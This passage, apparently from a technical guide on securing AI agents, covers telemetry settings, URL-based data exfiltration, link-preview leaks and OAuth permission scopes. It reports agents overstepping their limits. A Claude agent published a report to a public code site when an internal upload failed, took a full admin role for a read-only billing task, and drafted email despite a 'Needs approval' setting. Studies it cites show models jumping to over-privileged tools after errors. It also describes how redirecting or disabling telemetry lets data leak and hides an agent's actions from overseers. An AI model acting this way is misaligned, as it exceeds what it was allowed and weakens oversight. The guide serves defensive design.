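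The company could make an exception for its notification server. Ishymko's proposal allows this because local addresses are acceptable in some installations. But the IT department has to decide that this server should receive the notices before anyone can write the exception, and the agent then has no address to choose.

The other callbacks can work the same way. When the manager's agent gives a task to the accountant's agent, the harness can fill in the company's registered address for progress reports. For logins, the developer registers the redirect address and the back end includes it in each request. The network checks are still needed, because a name the IT department chose in March may point to a different server by June.

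## Telemetry destinations and other requests that carry data out

The nightly job may send only a one-line notice when it finishes, but its telemetry can include the manager's instruction, the accountant's email address and the contents of every customer export the agent opened. Agents also send data out in requests that don't look like messages. Opening a web page, showing an image or uploading code can send an outsider data from the user's files.

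### What agent telemetry contains

The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. The standard divides the data into signals. Metrics are measurements such as the cost of a session, logs record single events such as a tool call, and traces link all the steps that followed from one request.

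OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what software should record about a language model. It describes the model's instructions, users' messages and the model's answers as sensitive, and recommends leaving them out unless somebody opts in. Tool arguments and results are also optional. One field for the chat history can contain all of these, because the results of earlier tool calls are part of the conversation.

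Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code handles this. Exporting telemetry to a company's own service is off until somebody turns it on, and separate switches then add more content:

| Setting | What it adds | In the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry on, nothing else | Events, durations, prompt length, usually the user's email address | Some tool ran and succeeded |
| User prompts | The text of prompts, and of answers unless someone excludes them | The manager's instruction |
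| Tool details | Commands, file paths, web addresses and other arguments | The folder and the accountant's address |
| Tool content | What each tool received and returned, up to 60 KB per field | The customer exports the agent read |
| Raw requests | The whole conversation, including the operator's instructions | Nearly everything above |

Several of these switches can expose credentials, although none is labelled "credentials". If the agent runs a command that contains a password, the tool details include the full command. If it opens a file of secret keys, the tool content may include the keys.

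"Off by default" also means different things in different products. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex exports no logs until somebody enables them, and then leaves out the text of prompts. However, its record of each tool call includes a snippet of the output, which could come from a customer's file. Gemini CLI's telemetry is also off by default, but Coralogix, a monitoring company, lists the tool's prompt logging as on by default. A company that enables Gemini CLI's telemetry to track costs could therefore also start collecting its employees' prompts.

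Codex sends anonymous usage data to OpenAI unless someone disables it, and Claude Code sends operational data to Anthropic in a separate stream. Changing the address of the customer's own monitoring service does not affect either one.

### Who can change the address

The standard way to choose a destination is to set an environment variable, a named value that a program reads when it starts. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Exporter Configuration* defines `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT` as the base address for every signal. If nobody sets it, the data goes to a port on the same machine, where a collector (a program that receives telemetry and passes it on) may be listening.

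The specification also requires that each signal can have its own address, which overrides the general one. An operator can use this to send cost data to the finance department and security events to IT, but if the operator fixes only the general address, individual signals can still be redirected. Until version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, a developer could set a separate address for logs, which would then bypass the company's collector. Now, when an administrator sets the general address in managed settings, Claude Code discards any specific addresses the developer has set. Another address, for a test version of detailed tracing, could still redirect data until version 2.1.251.

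If the office manager's agent ran on Claude Code, the IT department could use managed settings like these, based on an example from Anthropic:

| Variable | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT` | The address of the company's collector | Fixes the destination for every signal |
| `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL` | `grpc` | Sets how the data travels |
| `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` | `otlp` | Sends logs to the collector |
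| `OTEL_METRICS_EXPORTER` | `otlp` | Sends metrics to the collector |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` | `1` | Turns telemetry on |

It is easy to overlook the settings that determine whether the program exports logs and metrics. If the administrator leaves them out, a developer's own setting can switch off either signal, even though the address is locked.

Codex reads some settings from a file inside the project folder, but it ignores any telemetry settings there and displays a warning. Project files often come from someone else, and the agent edits them, so the project's author or the agent could otherwise choose where the user's logs go. Telemetry settings belong in the user's own configuration file, outside the project. In its default sandbox, Codex has to ask before editing that file, but not if the user runs it with full access.

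An organisation that manages Codex also has to choose between two kinds of setting. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which return at the next launch. A managed default is a convenient way to distribute a telemetry address, but it doesn't stop users from changing it. Gemini CLI has a similar weakness, because Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that environment variables can override the address in the settings file. An operator who makes the file read-only therefore also has to control how the program starts.

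### Two separate harms

Changing a telemetry address can give an outsider the data and deprive the operator of a record of what the agent did. These harms often occur together, but they don't have to:

| Change | Outsider gets the data | Operator loses the record |
|---|---|---|
| A new address replaces the old one | Yes | Yes |
| A second address receives a copy | Yes | No |
| Somebody turns the export off | No | Yes |

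The leak can begin within seconds, because Claude Code sends log events every five seconds by default. It can also include the credential that Claude Code uses to log in to the monitoring service. When an administrator supplies this credential through managed settings, Claude Code discards every address the developer has set, so that the credential can't go to a collector the administrator didn't choose.

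Changing the log address can also leave the IT department without a record of what the agent did. Claude Code's events show which tool calls went ahead, who or what allowed them, and when somebody switched to a less restrictive permission mode. The IT department would look there first if the nightly job started deleting the wrong files. Even the record of the agent changing the log address may go to the new address. An attacker may care more about keeping these records from the IT department than about getting the data. But an agent could also turn off logging for an innocent reason, such as stopping error messages from a collector that is down.

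### Protecting the data and the record

The operator should set the telemetry address somewhere the agent can't change it, for the same reasons that apply to callback URLs. This stops the agent from redirecting its own telemetry, but not that of other programs it runs. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to those programs, so any that send telemetry need their own address, which the agent may be able to supply in the command that runs them. A company that builds its own agent should also check its code for telemetry settings, because Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Environment Variables Reference* warns that settings in the code override environment variables.

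The operator should also remove sensitive fields before the data leaves. The most reliable method is not to record them, which is why the opt-in switches matter. If the company needs the content, a collector can filter it. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example filter that removes values resembling access keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and GitHub. Such keys are easy to find because they start with fixed letters, but a filter like this won't catch a customer's name or an ordinary password. It also won't filter telemetry that the agent sends straight to another address instead of through the collector.

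Removing detail makes the record less useful. When tool details are turned off, Claude Code replaces the name of a tool from an outside server with `mcp_tool` in most cases and omits its arguments. IT staff could see that some tool ran at two in the morning, but not that it deleted the archive. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and including only a reference to it in the telemetry. IT staff could then check every night that the job ran, and only an investigator could open the list of files.

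Restricting the network provides a second barrier if somebody changes the address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional filter for Codex that blocks every outside destination the operator hasn't listed. Codex's network access is off by default, but if the operator turns it on without the filter, commands can contact any address. Codex also needs network access to reach a telemetry collector.

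This restriction would be very strong if the agent needed no other connection, but the office manager's agent also has to send email, which can carry data out. Many companies also use a monitoring service with thousands of customers, so the operator has to lock both the address and the credential that identifies the company's account. If the agent's commands can reach the collector, they may also be able to send it false records, particularly if it accepts data without a credential.

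None of these measures alerts the operator when telemetry stops, so missing telemetry should trigger an alarm. SecureAuth's *Send Gemini CLI telemetry to Agent Authority* shows how easily telemetry can be lost by accident. Gemini CLI's default protocol doesn't work with SecureAuth's service. If the administrator forgets to change it, the program sends nothing and neither side reports an error.

Anthropic leaves alarms to the company's monitoring service. It suggests alerts for cost spikes, unusual token use and large numbers of sessions, which all detect too much activity. An alarm for missing data works only if the company knows when to expect data. This is simple for the nightly job, which should produce a record soon after two o'clock. It is harder for a programmer's agent, because an empty log may only mean that the programmer is on holiday. The operator could compare the log with the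 model provider's bill, which would show use that the telemetry missed.

A missing-data alarm can't prevent a leak, and it won't go off if a stranger receives a copy while the original still arrives. Each signal needs its own alarm, because one that goes off only when all data stops will miss diverted logs if metrics keep arriving. False alarms are another problem. If one night in 100 has a harmless connection failure, the manager's job causes about four false alarms a year. A company with 200 such jobs would get about two a night, and its staff might soon ignore them.

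### Web addresses that contain data

When an agent opens a page, the website receives the page's full address, so hostile text can leak private information by getting the agent to load an address that contains it. The user may not see this happen, because images and previews load in the background.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard that the company introduced for ChatGPT and its agents:

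1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If it is there, the agent can load it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation.

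The crawler found the address without using any information about the user, so the address is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. If the office manager asks the agent to compare prices for archive storage, a supplier's public price page would pass, but the same address with a customer's name added to the end would fail because the crawler has never found it.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found two problems. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's site. A short list also excludes most of the web, so users would see frequent warnings and learn to click through them. A longer list would reduce the warnings but add more sites that might redirect the agent.

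The exact-address rule will still cause some needless warnings. A parcel-tracking page, a document shared by private link and an article published an hour ago may all be harmless but missing from the crawler's records. OpenAI's post includes no figures on how often users see the warning or what they do next, so it is unclear how much the rule improves on a list of sites. A user who knows why the parcel page has an unusual address can make a sensible decision, but that is harder to do with an unfamiliar callback URL.

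OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself. A page that passes this safeguard could still be inaccurate, contain hostile instructions, or otherwise deceive the agent or the user.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the new safeguard a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Its author reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. An agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of which public pages to open, even when every address is harmless. Willison described a similar weakness in Claude's web tool. Embrace The Red suggests limiting repeated visits to the same address, which would slow such leaks but not stop them.

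The author also worries that some OpenAI products may not use the safeguard. An earlier version, from December 2023, was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps, so it didn't protect people who used ChatGPT there instead of in a browser.

An agent can leak data through a request that another program makes. Many chat programs automatically load any link in a message to display a preview. Willison (2024) explained that if an agent writes a link containing private data, the preview can send that data to the linked site. PromptArmor warned in 2026 that this still affected agents in messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, and that the popular agent OpenClaw was exposed by default on Telegram. A check on the agent's own web requests would miss the leak because the chat program loads the page. The operator can turn previews off, and an app that posts to Slack can disable them for its own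 messages.

By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce exposure to hostile text, but it should also keep the search out of websites' logs. The results may be out of date, and OpenAI still receives the query. When Codex has full access, it uses live results unless the user chooses otherwise.

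### When an internal upload failed

Anthropic describes a case where Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. It doesn't mention any attacker or hostile text. The agent seems to have treated the destination as a detail it could change to get the report delivered, much as it might try another command after an error, but for the company, the internal destination was an essential part of the task.

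A check for suspicious websites might not have helped, since programmers use public code-sharing sites every day. OpenAI's crawler check is meant to detect private data in the address, but in this case the private data was in the report.

The classifier checks whether a code push is going somewhere public, private or trusted, and the same check applies to pull requests. Anthropic also gave the classifier separate rules for where secrets may go and where confidential material may go. The check has to consider the content and the destination together, because publishing an open-source project's code on a public site is correct, but publishing a customer's data there is a leak.

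Checking that a repository is private before a push is not enough to protect the data. The repository may belong to a stranger, who could then read whatever is pushed there. A company's own private repository may also become public later, along with its history. The check can't prevent that, so the company also needs a rule about who may change a repository's visibility.

### Three ways to judge a destination

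A harness can ask who owns a destination, whether its exact address is already public, or whether the operator has registered it. The answers differ for some ordinary cases:

| Destination | Trusted owner | Exact address already public | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's account at a monitoring service | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger's account at the same service | Yes | No | No |
| A supplier's price page | Yes | Yes | No |
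| The same page with a customer's name in the address | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger's public web page | No | Yes | No |
| A new post on a public code-sharing site | Yes | Possibly | No |

Ownership of the destination is a poor way to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones when the destination is a large service where anyone can open an account. It is more useful when the harness can identify who owns the specific account or repository, as when an agent pushes code to the company's own repository. Even then, ownership doesn't determine which data may go there, since the sales team's repository may be the wrong place for payroll data.

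The public-address test suits reading, because loading a page sends out little besides its address. The test lets an agent visit millions of pages that nobody at the company has approved. It is the wrong test for uploads, messages or telemetry, because an agent could send a whole customer list to a form at a public address.

Registration is the safest test for sending data, because the operator has chosen both the recipient and the account. But it would make web research nearly impossible, and somebody has to remove old entries. The office manager's agent could sensibly require registered destinations for telemetry, callbacks and uploads, and use the public-address test for web pages. The manager could approve any new email recipient.

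Under these rules, the agent in Anthropic's case could not have published the report, but it still couldn't have delivered it. The harness also needs an instruction for failed deliveries. For example, the harness could keep the report on the company's own system, retry the internal drive every hour and alert the IT department if the drive was still unavailable in the morning.

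## Permission scopes

The office manager's company can register the addresses to control where the nightly job sends data. It also has to limit what the job can access, because an agent with the correct callback URL can still delete the wrong folder. When the agent set up the job, it asked for three scopes (read files, delete files and send mail) that would last until someone revoked them.

Limits that people set in advance are the most common safeguard in agent products. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 products they examined had some way to configure permitted folders, services or networks, while 15 asked users to approve individual actions.

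### How a token gets its scopes

An access token gets its scopes during the OAuth login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure for agents, which would work like this for the company's file service:

1. The agent's client calls the file service without a token. The service refuses the call, and its reply should name the scope the call needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, which issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
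3. The manager or an administrator consents or declines. The authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested.
4. The authorization server issues a token for use with the file service alone.
5. On each call, the file service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for that service, and that its scopes cover the operation.

The service also has to check the manager's own rights. A token with `files:delete` shouldn't let the agent delete payroll files that the manager can't delete. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists relying on token scopes alone as a common mistake.

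Scopes have no effect on a server that doesn't check them. Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and many servers don't use it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an audit in which 380 of 414 publicly reachable servers lacked OAuth. Most servers either required no credential or used a fixed token. A fixed token can keep strangers out, but it gives users no scopes to approve.

### Requesting, granting and using a permission

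| Act | Effect | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting | Asks for a right | It may report what it needs, but the harness should write the request |
| Granting | Gives the client that right | No, this is for the user, an administrator or a policy they have set |
| Using | Carries out an action with the right | Yes, subject to any confirmation rule |

If the file service refuses a deletion and returns the required scope, `files:delete`, ordinary client code can copy that name into the permission request, so the model doesn't have to write it. The agent still influences the request by choosing which operation to attempt. A hostile comment in a customer export could lead it to try deleting a whole folder, and the client would then ask the manager for permission. The operator can prevent this by fixing a maximum set of scopes for each job and having the client stop, without asking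 anyone, when an operation needs a scope outside that set.

In a company, an administrator is often better placed than the user to grant permissions. Descope, which sells login software, notes that an official extension to the protocol now gives a company's identity provider (its central login system) a governing role.

A grant doesn't show that the user approves of every later use. WorkOS, another vendor of login software, describes an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and its scope is sufficient, so the call proceeds. According to WorkOS, the protocol has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm first. The harness therefore has to hold destructive calls for approval, even when the token permits them.

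### Why an agent might choose too much

Developers reward agents for finishing tasks. A refusal can stop an agent from finishing, while an unnecessarily broad permission usually carries no penalty. Training might therefore teach an agent to prefer whichever grant is least likely to lead to a refusal. The evidence for this hypothesis about motive is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour.

In the case at Anthropic, Claude chose a full administrative role when asked to set up read-only billing access. This fits the hypothesis, because requests made with that role would almost never have been refused. However, Anthropic doesn't say why Claude chose it, and Claude may have misjudged which role was suitable.

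In this case, Claude was granting access as well as requesting it. An agent that can assign any role could give itself or anyone else full control. The operator should restrict which roles the agent can assign, so that a request for billing access can only result in a billing role.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested a related behaviour in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call. In more than 30% of their tasks, six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks, but only five times as its first choice. It had already tried one ordinary tool in 13 of those tasks and two in 35.

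Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and also ran three small ones without the errors. The two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks without the errors, but turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks with them. The errors made no difference to the third model, Llama-3.1-8B.

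These results support the idea that obstacles push some agents towards more powerful tools. They don't establish that a reward for finishing is the cause, and the obstacles were temporary faults in simulated tools, not refusals because the agent lacked a scope. *FORTIS* (2026), another test of excessive privilege, suggests that misunderstanding is also a cause. Some models assumed that a request with several targets required a broad tool, when they could have used a narrow one several times.

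Yang and colleagues also trained models with a reward that penalised early use of powerful tools. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Rewards can therefore make a model more restrained, but this doesn't prove that earlier rewards made it less restrained. Agents don't always turn to more powerful tools when ordinary ones fail. In most of Parkinson and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried the three ordinary tools once each, reported the errors and stopped without finishing the task.

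Models can also recognise a small grant when asked. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gave six leading models lists of grants, any of which would work, and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. The models avoided needlessly large grants in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. An agent whose task is failing has no such list and may not have been told to minimise authority.

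Labels and instructions help, but not enough to replace limits that the software enforces. Parkinson and colleagues added a privilege rating to each tool's description and told the models to prefer the least powerful tool. With both changes, the large Qwen3.5 model completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. With the ratings alone, it mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one.

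### Asking for more after a refusal

The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes for finding and reading things, and adding others only when an operation needs them. If the nightly job's token has only `files:read`, its first deletion fails. The file service should return the error `insufficient_scope` and name `files:delete` as the missing scope. The client then requests a new token, prompts the manager for consent, and retries the deletion.

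This approach limits the damage from a stolen token and lets the manager see why the agent is requesting the new right. It also gives the company a clearer record of when each right was added and for which operation.

The service should name every scope the operation needs in one reply, so that the manager doesn't have to approve them one by one. It may also include related scopes, or ones it expects the client to need soon. But under the same guidance, it is a mistake to bundle unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. If a service expects an agent to delete files after reading them, it could plausibly justify either including the delete scope or leaving it out. The narrowest reply is safer when a new scope permits something destructive.

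### Publish few scopes, but request every one listed

A server can publish a list of scopes called `scopes_supported`. Under the protocol's guidance, developers should not put every possible scope in it. Yet if the server's first refusal doesn't include a scope, the client should request everything on the list.

The two rules are consistent if the list is short, and under the specification, it is meant to contain only what basic functions need. The stated reason for requesting everything is that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough about each service to choose. The authorization server and the user can then decide what to grant.

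That is a fair reason not to make the client guess, but this approach relies on the server's developer to keep the list short. The guidance describes an attack in which a server published every scope, the client requested them all, and someone stole the token. It also warns that users may abandon a consent page that lists too many scopes. Others will probably accept them all, so leaving the decision to the user offers little protection.

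An operator can keep the rule's convenience by having the client request only scopes that are on both the server's list and the operator's own:

requested scopes = published scopes ∩ scopes the operator permits

Suppose the file service publishes `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete`, `files:share` and `files:admin`, and the IT department permits only `files:read` and `files:delete` for this job. The client then requests those two scopes instead of all five. If the service later adds a sixth scope, the job doesn't acquire it automatically.

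### New scopes added to old ones

When the client requests a new scope, it should also request its previous scopes again. A token that began with `files:read` may therefore gain `files:delete` on Monday and `files:share` on Thursday.

A server may name only the scope that the current operation lacks. If a client that can already read files requests only the deletion scope, its new token may not permit reading. The next read then fails, the client requests `files:read` alone, and it loses the right to delete. The software company WunderGraph hit an endless loop of this kind with a client that didn't accumulate scopes, as its *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes the client responsible for combining old and new scopes, so servers don't have to track which scopes each client holds. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, connects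 this change with long-running work whose permission needs may grow.

Accumulating scopes within a single task seems to do little harm. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight operations on Google's services. A client that took the narrowest sufficient scope at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Even a client that always took the widest of the minimal options exceeded that grant in 5.5% of workflows.

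The simulation doesn't cover a client that keeps its scopes after the workflow ends. The office manager's agent may need `files:share` once to send a colleague a document, but the nightly job doesn't need it. The client should combine scopes within a task but request them afresh for each new task. The nightly job should have its own tokens, whose scopes other work can't expand.

Under the rule, the client combines the new scopes with those it previously requested, including any that the user declined. If the manager refuses `files:share`, a client that follows the rule literally will request it again alongside the next scope. The guidance recommends keeping a record of recent failures to avoid repeated requests, and it would make sense to record the manager's refusals too.

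### The smallest scopes for the nightly job

Assume that the company's file and mail services offer simple scopes with these illustrative names:

| Part of the job | Smallest usable scope | What it also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding old exports and preparing the summary | `files:read` | Reading every file the manager can read |
| Deleting the exports | `files:delete` | Deleting any of those files that the manager may delete, whatever their age |
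| Emailing the accountant | `mail:send` | Sending anything to anyone |
| Sending the finishing notice and telemetry | None, because the harness sends them | |

The job doesn't need to read the mailbox, share files or change permissions. But if the manager can delete 60,000 files, a token issued to delete tonight's 214 files also allows deleting the other 59,786. No scope in the table limits access to exports, to files older than 90 days or to a specific recipient.

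There isn't always a single smallest grant. Xu counts one grant as smaller than another when the operations it permits are a proper subset of those the other permits, so if two grants each permit something the other doesn't, neither is smaller. For example, to manage a company's registered applications through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its business services, an agent could hold either one permission that allows 243 operations, of which 153 change something, or two permissions that together allow 297 operations, of which 20 change something.

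Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, but for only 3.2% of those built from Google's resource groups. The tasks were derived from the structure of Microsoft's and Google's permission tables, not from real use, so agents may meet the problem more or less often in practice. When they do, someone has to decide whether broad read access or narrow write access is the greater risk. The answer depends on which losses the company using the agent can tolerate, which is a reason to leave the choice to the operator.

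### Adding the limits that a scope name leaves out

RFC 9396, an OAuth standard from 2023, lets a client describe the access it wants in a structured form called a rich authorization request. For the nightly job, it might contain:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "file_cleanup",
    "actions": ["read", "delete"],
    "identifier": "customer-exports",
    "minimum_age_days": 90
  },
  {
    "type": "outgoing_mail",
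    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipients": ["(the accountant's address)"]
  }
]
```

The standard requires a `type` field and offers common fields such as `actions` and `identifier`. Whoever defines a type can add other fields, such as the age limit here. The authorization server can show these limits on the consent page and attach them to the token, and the file service enforces them on each call. The manager would see "delete customer exports older than 90 days" instead of "delete files".

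Both the authorization server and the service have to support the type. An authorization server must reject a type it doesn't recognise, so a company can't add an age limit to someone else's file service just by writing one in the request. The Model Context Protocol's core authorization rules don't build on RFC 9396. The harness should also write the request from the operator's settings, because an agent that could change 90 days to zero would be setting its own permission.

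If the service supports only broad scopes, the company can put the limits inside the tool. It could replace `delete_files` with `delete_old_exports`, which takes no arguments. The tool's code selects the folder, calculates each file's age and deletes the old exports with a token that the agent never receives. Similarly, a mail tool can have the accountant's address built in.

This works with almost any service, but the token inside the tool still has broad rights, so a bug in the tool or a thief with the token could delete other files. The PocketOS agent used a token it found on the user's machine to carry out its deletion, so the company has to store the tool's token where the agent's commands can't read it. Having the file service enforce the limits is better when possible, because the limits then also apply to a stolen token.

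Neither method can determine whether a customer still needs an old export, so a person still has to decide that.

### Expiry and revocation

A short-lived access token limits how long a thief can use it. But the nightly job has to run for months while the manager is asleep, so the authorization server can issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the manager again. Anyone who steals the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens, so having each one expire in an hour gives limited protection.

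The protocol allows a client to request a refresh token, but the authorization server determines whether to issue one. For this job, the company could let the whole grant expire after three months. Someone would then have to decide whether the exports still need deleting every night.

Revoking a token ends access early, but not always immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the authorization server whether it has been revoked. If the IT department revokes a one-hour token five minutes after it was issued, such a service may accept it for another 55 minutes. To stop a deletion already in progress, IT also needs a way to stop the job itself.

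People are more willing to revoke a narrow token. If every agent in an office shares one token, revoking it interrupts everyone's work, so IT may hesitate even while a nightly job is deleting the wrong files. If that job has its own token, revoking it stops only that job.

### Borrowed rights and the agent's own

An agent can act with rights borrowed from a user or with an account of its own. With borrowed rights, a properly designed service applies both limits:

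what the agent can do = what its scopes permit ∩ what the user may do

This stops the manager from using the agent to reach payroll files. But the service's records may show only the manager's name, so it can be hard to tell who deleted a file. The job may also fail when the manager leaves the company, or gain new access when the manager is promoted.

An agent with its own account has whatever rights an administrator assigns. Its actions are recorded under that account, and the job doesn't depend on one employee. But the agent can become a confused deputy, using its rights on behalf of people who can instruct it but lack those rights themselves. To prevent this, a shared office assistant with access to every department's files would have to check each requester's rights before acting.

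For the nightly job, its own account is better if that account can reach only the exports folder and only the IT department can change the task. For an assistant that answers different people's requests, it is safer to use the rights of the person making each request. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that is refused access for lack of a scope should normally request that scope if it is acting for a user, but may stop immediately if it is acting on its own behalf. The nightly job should stop, since nobody is awake to consider the request.

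### How agents ask and what the software enforces

Michael and Roesner divided permission systems into three parts: how users state what they allow, how software turns that into a rule, and how it enforces the rule. The 21 research proposals they surveyed let users state permissions in these ways, with one proposal counted twice because it offers two:

| How the user states a permission | Proposals |
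|---|---|
| Not at all, because software predicts it from the request or context | 5 |
| In ordinary language | 6 |
| By labelling data as private or public | 3 |
| By choosing from a fixed list | 5 |
| By writing structured rules | 2 |
| By writing code | 1 |

The office manager can most easily write permissions in ordinary language, but a model may have to convert "only old exports" into a rule, and it can get the rule wrong. Structured rules avoid that step but take more skill to write. Twelve proposals enforce permissions through ordinary code or the user's own decisions rather than a model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals combines easy input, formally defined rules and this kind of enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

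In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In several cases, the permission shown on screen differed from the one the software enforced. They set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm in itself, but a user who chose that setting had reason to expect Claude to ask first.

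Claude Cowork asked before it gained access to a folder, but users could not then withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without access, but old sessions kept it if the user returned to them. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed a permission. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail in that browser without asking.

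The researchers tested only a few tasks and couldn't inspect the code. The products change quickly, so the failures may since have disappeared. Any operator can still run a useful test based on them by revoking a permission and then asking the agent to use it.

### Do narrow scopes lead to worse review?

Narrow scopes can mean more consent pages, and people who see many requests review them less carefully. If a company divides one broad permission into twenty, a manager could accept all twenty without reading them. Rules that users write in advance don't necessarily help. As *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out, a rule that requires the agent to ask still leaves the user to decide each time.

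One response is to request several narrow scopes together. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, August 2026) proposes that an agent collect the scopes for a whole workflow and ask for consent once. The proposal is a draft, not an adopted standard. Asking once reduces interruptions, but the agent has to predict which scopes it will need, and it holds the rights for the last step from the beginning. This approach also lets the agent choose the scopes, a choice the operator should make.

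The nightly job avoids this problem because its steps are known in advance. The IT department can approve the narrow permissions for all the steps once, and the client can treat any need for further permissions as an error. The manager then sees no permission requests.

Narrow permissions can also reduce the number of actions that need confirmation. If the file service lets the job delete only old exports that have a backup, a mistaken deletion is easy to repair, so the harness can delete the files without asking the user. With a broad token, every deletion would be dangerous enough to justify asking.

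The objection is stronger for an assistant that handles whatever the manager asks, because the manager would soon tire of separate requests for each permission. The operator could group harmless reading rights into one scope and keep deletion, sharing and sending separate. The assistant would then have more read access than some tasks need, so a leak could expose more, but the manager would get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.
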